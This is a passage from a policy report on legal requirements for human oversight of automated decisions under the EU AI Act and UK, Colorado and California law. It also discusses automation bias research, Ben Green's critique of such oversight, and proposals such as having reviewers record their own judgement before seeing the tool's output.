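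The Commission has published examples of what the list covers in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. Together with the amended dates, they give this picture:

| Tool | High-risk? | Articles 14 and 26 apply from | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, including an agency's scores that lenders use | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
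| Reoffending scores in criminal courts | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Tools that draft judgments or choose precedents to fit the facts | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Court transcription and searches of evidence | No | – | No |
| Emergency-department triage without diagnosis | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 | No |
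| Handling of private health insurance claims | Not under the insurance category | – | No |

The last row matters for cases like the one against UnitedHealth. The Act covers tools that set the price of health insurance, but the Commission considers claims handling a separate activity. A European private insurer using a tool like nH Predict would therefore probably not have these duties, but a public authority using one to decide who is eligible for care would.

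The high-risk category also divides court tools awkwardly. It includes a program that drafts a ruling but not one that only searches the evidence and builds a chronology. If a clerk copies an invented fact from that chronology into a draft ruling, the harm could be the same as if a program had written the draft.

Many existing tools will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. In 2031, a private hospital could therefore buy an old model of a diagnostic tool that has never been subject to Article 14. It is also unclear whether a simple points table counts as an AI system.

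For medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14 where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals will still need competent overseers.

Article 86, which the amendment did not postpone, has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not help many people yet. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk only take effect in December 2027, so a bank could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk before then. The exemption for existing systems also appears to cover the whole Act, including Article 86. A court would have to settle both points.

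### Awareness of a bias is not protection from it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They identify two problems with how it names the bias.

The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes. A software company that adds a warning to the screen still cannot control how many cases a bank gives each loan officer, or whether a manager criticises officers who depart from the score.

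The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would have to know what the overseer should have decided without it, and for many decisions nobody knows. This is a serious obstacle in a single case but less so across many, because a deployer can withhold the output from overseers in a random sample of cases and compare the results, as the researchers did in the Spanish trial of family doctors.

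Awareness may not help much, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness. Such standards would be an improvement because they could require a provider to test its interface on real users, but they would still be aimed mainly at the provider.

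While the EU was preparing the Act, the European Parliament warned in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people working with AI can miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The final Act mentions automation bias but not this loss of practice.

### The UK, Colorado and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of GDPR Article 22 in February 2026. Companies may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people without first finding an exception that allows it, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a company must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision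 by profiling the person.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced a much broader 2024 AI law before the older law took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, and starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

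California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but only where a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if that person:

1. knows how to interpret and use the tool's output
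2. analyses the output and any other relevant information
3. has the authority to make or change the decision

If nobody meets this test, consumers can generally opt out of the automated decision, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn it. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and healthcare providers hold under federal law, so the rules cover fewer loans and treatments than the list suggests. A separate law, SB 1120, allows only clinicians to decide whether care is medically necessary.

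| Law | When it applies | What people can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention | In force |
| Colorado | A tool materially influences the decision | An explanation, correction of data, human review in some cases | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California | A tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Information, and an opt-out or an appeal to a human | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

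The British and Californian rules do not apply to decisions with real human involvement, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. The definition of involvement is therefore crucial. California's is more precise, but a reviewer with the required knowledge and authority could still read the file carelessly, and the company's records might look the same as they would after a careful review. Colorado's test avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that a human makes with a tool's help.

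None of the three laws covers judges' use of risk scores in setting bail or sentences as the AI Act does. The British and Colorado rules could cover a loan refusal, depending on how the lender used the score and, in Colorado, on the state's exemptions.

### Green's objection

Laws of this kind assume that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and argued that this assumption was untested and that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. In his view, the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a poor tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

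The working conditions make this worse. As Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports, Green has noted that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases.

Human reviewers can also shift responsibility to the tool. Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that judges used an official recommendation as protection from blame. If court administrators can say that the judge made the decision, and the judge can say that the tool recommended it, the person in jail may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

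Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to:

1. justify using an algorithm for this decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works
2. submit that justification to public review and obtain democratic approval

Colorado has moved the other way with a new law that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to disclosures, explanations and human review after an unfavourable decision. Consumers therefore depend more on human review, the safeguard that Green trusts least.

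An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but it would need many cases. To estimate the share caught to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it would need about 96 wrong recommendations (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² ≈ 96). If the tool errs in 5% of cases, collecting that many would take around 1,900 ordinary cases. Planting errors in past cases would be quicker, but reviewers who see frequent errors may become more watchful than they are at work.

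### What defenders can reply

The evidence supports Green's claim that human oversight is unreliable, but it does not show that oversight never works. The Wisconsin judge probably did better than the Public Safety Assessment would have done alone, and a few judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than their algorithm. The Swedish breast-screening trial is weaker support for oversight than it seems, because it shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but not that they do better than the AI would alone.

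A supporter of these laws could also say that Green judges oversight by only one of its purposes. A defendant may be entitled to have a judge listen even if the judge predicts no better than a formula. This is a good argument for a hearing, but it does little to justify review by someone who has five minutes, never meets the person and signs what the tool recommends.

The best reply to Green's test is that bail judges never had to show they could predict misconduct before they started jailing people, and in that city most of them apparently did worse than the tool. An agency that had to wait years to prove that its oversight worked might keep making worse decisions in the meantime. The test would be fairer if the agency also had to report how well its staff decide without the tool. A short pilot with random assignment, as in Wisconsin, could measure both the oversight and the staff's unaided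 decisions.

Green's proposal also suits a government agency better than a bank, because voters have no obvious role in approving a private lender's software. A financial regulator could still require the same evidence.

### Making review more than a signature

Besides requiring a competent reviewer, a law could require more time for each review, which would be the simplest change. A reviewer with 60 cases in a six-hour day has six minutes for each, including reading the file. Short hearings may partly explain the mid-Atlantic judges' poor results, but none of the studies of judges or doctors compared short reviews with long ones. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include time, though the Act sets no minimum time.

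Reviewers also need authority to depart from the tool, which strict targets like those reported at UnitedHealth would take away. Authority alone is not enough, because the bail judges had it and often used it badly. Rules that require reasons only for an override can discourage overrides, since agreeing is less work. Requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements as well would reduce the difference in work, but no one seems to have tested this.

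Better evidence supports having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants disliked the most effective ones.

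The method therefore makes reviewers more independent, which helps only if they are good at judging when the tool is wrong. If the tool is usually right and the reviewers are not, they will reject more of its good advice.

Regulators could also audit how often reviewers override the tool. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but a higher rate proves little. Suppose that a tool gives 80 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases:

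| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 60 of 80 | 40 of 920 | 10% | 60 |
| Overrides at random | 8 of 80 | 92 of 920 | 10% | 164 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, but one removes a quarter of the errors and the other doubles them. Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern among real judges. An audit therefore has to check whether the overrides were right, using later outcomes or independent reviews of a random sample. The six months of logs that the AI Act requires may not be enough, because a borrower can take years to default.

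The remaining option is an appeal to someone who has not seen the score and so cannot defer to it. This person would have to examine the application or medical records afresh. The research on credit, bail and medicine includes no trial of such appeals, but the Spanish experiment gives a rough idea of their likely effect. Doctors who could not see the tool's wrong suggestions still made many of the same mistakes, presumably because the same cases are hard for people and tools. Hiding the score would therefore prevent only some of the mistakes that reviewers share with the tool, if any.

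A reviewer who never sees the score loses any useful information it contains. None of these laws requires an appeal to a reviewer who has not seen the score, and California's test for human involvement requires the reviewer to analyse the tool's output. A bank could combine an independent judgement with that analysis by having a second loan officer record a decision on the application before opening the score.
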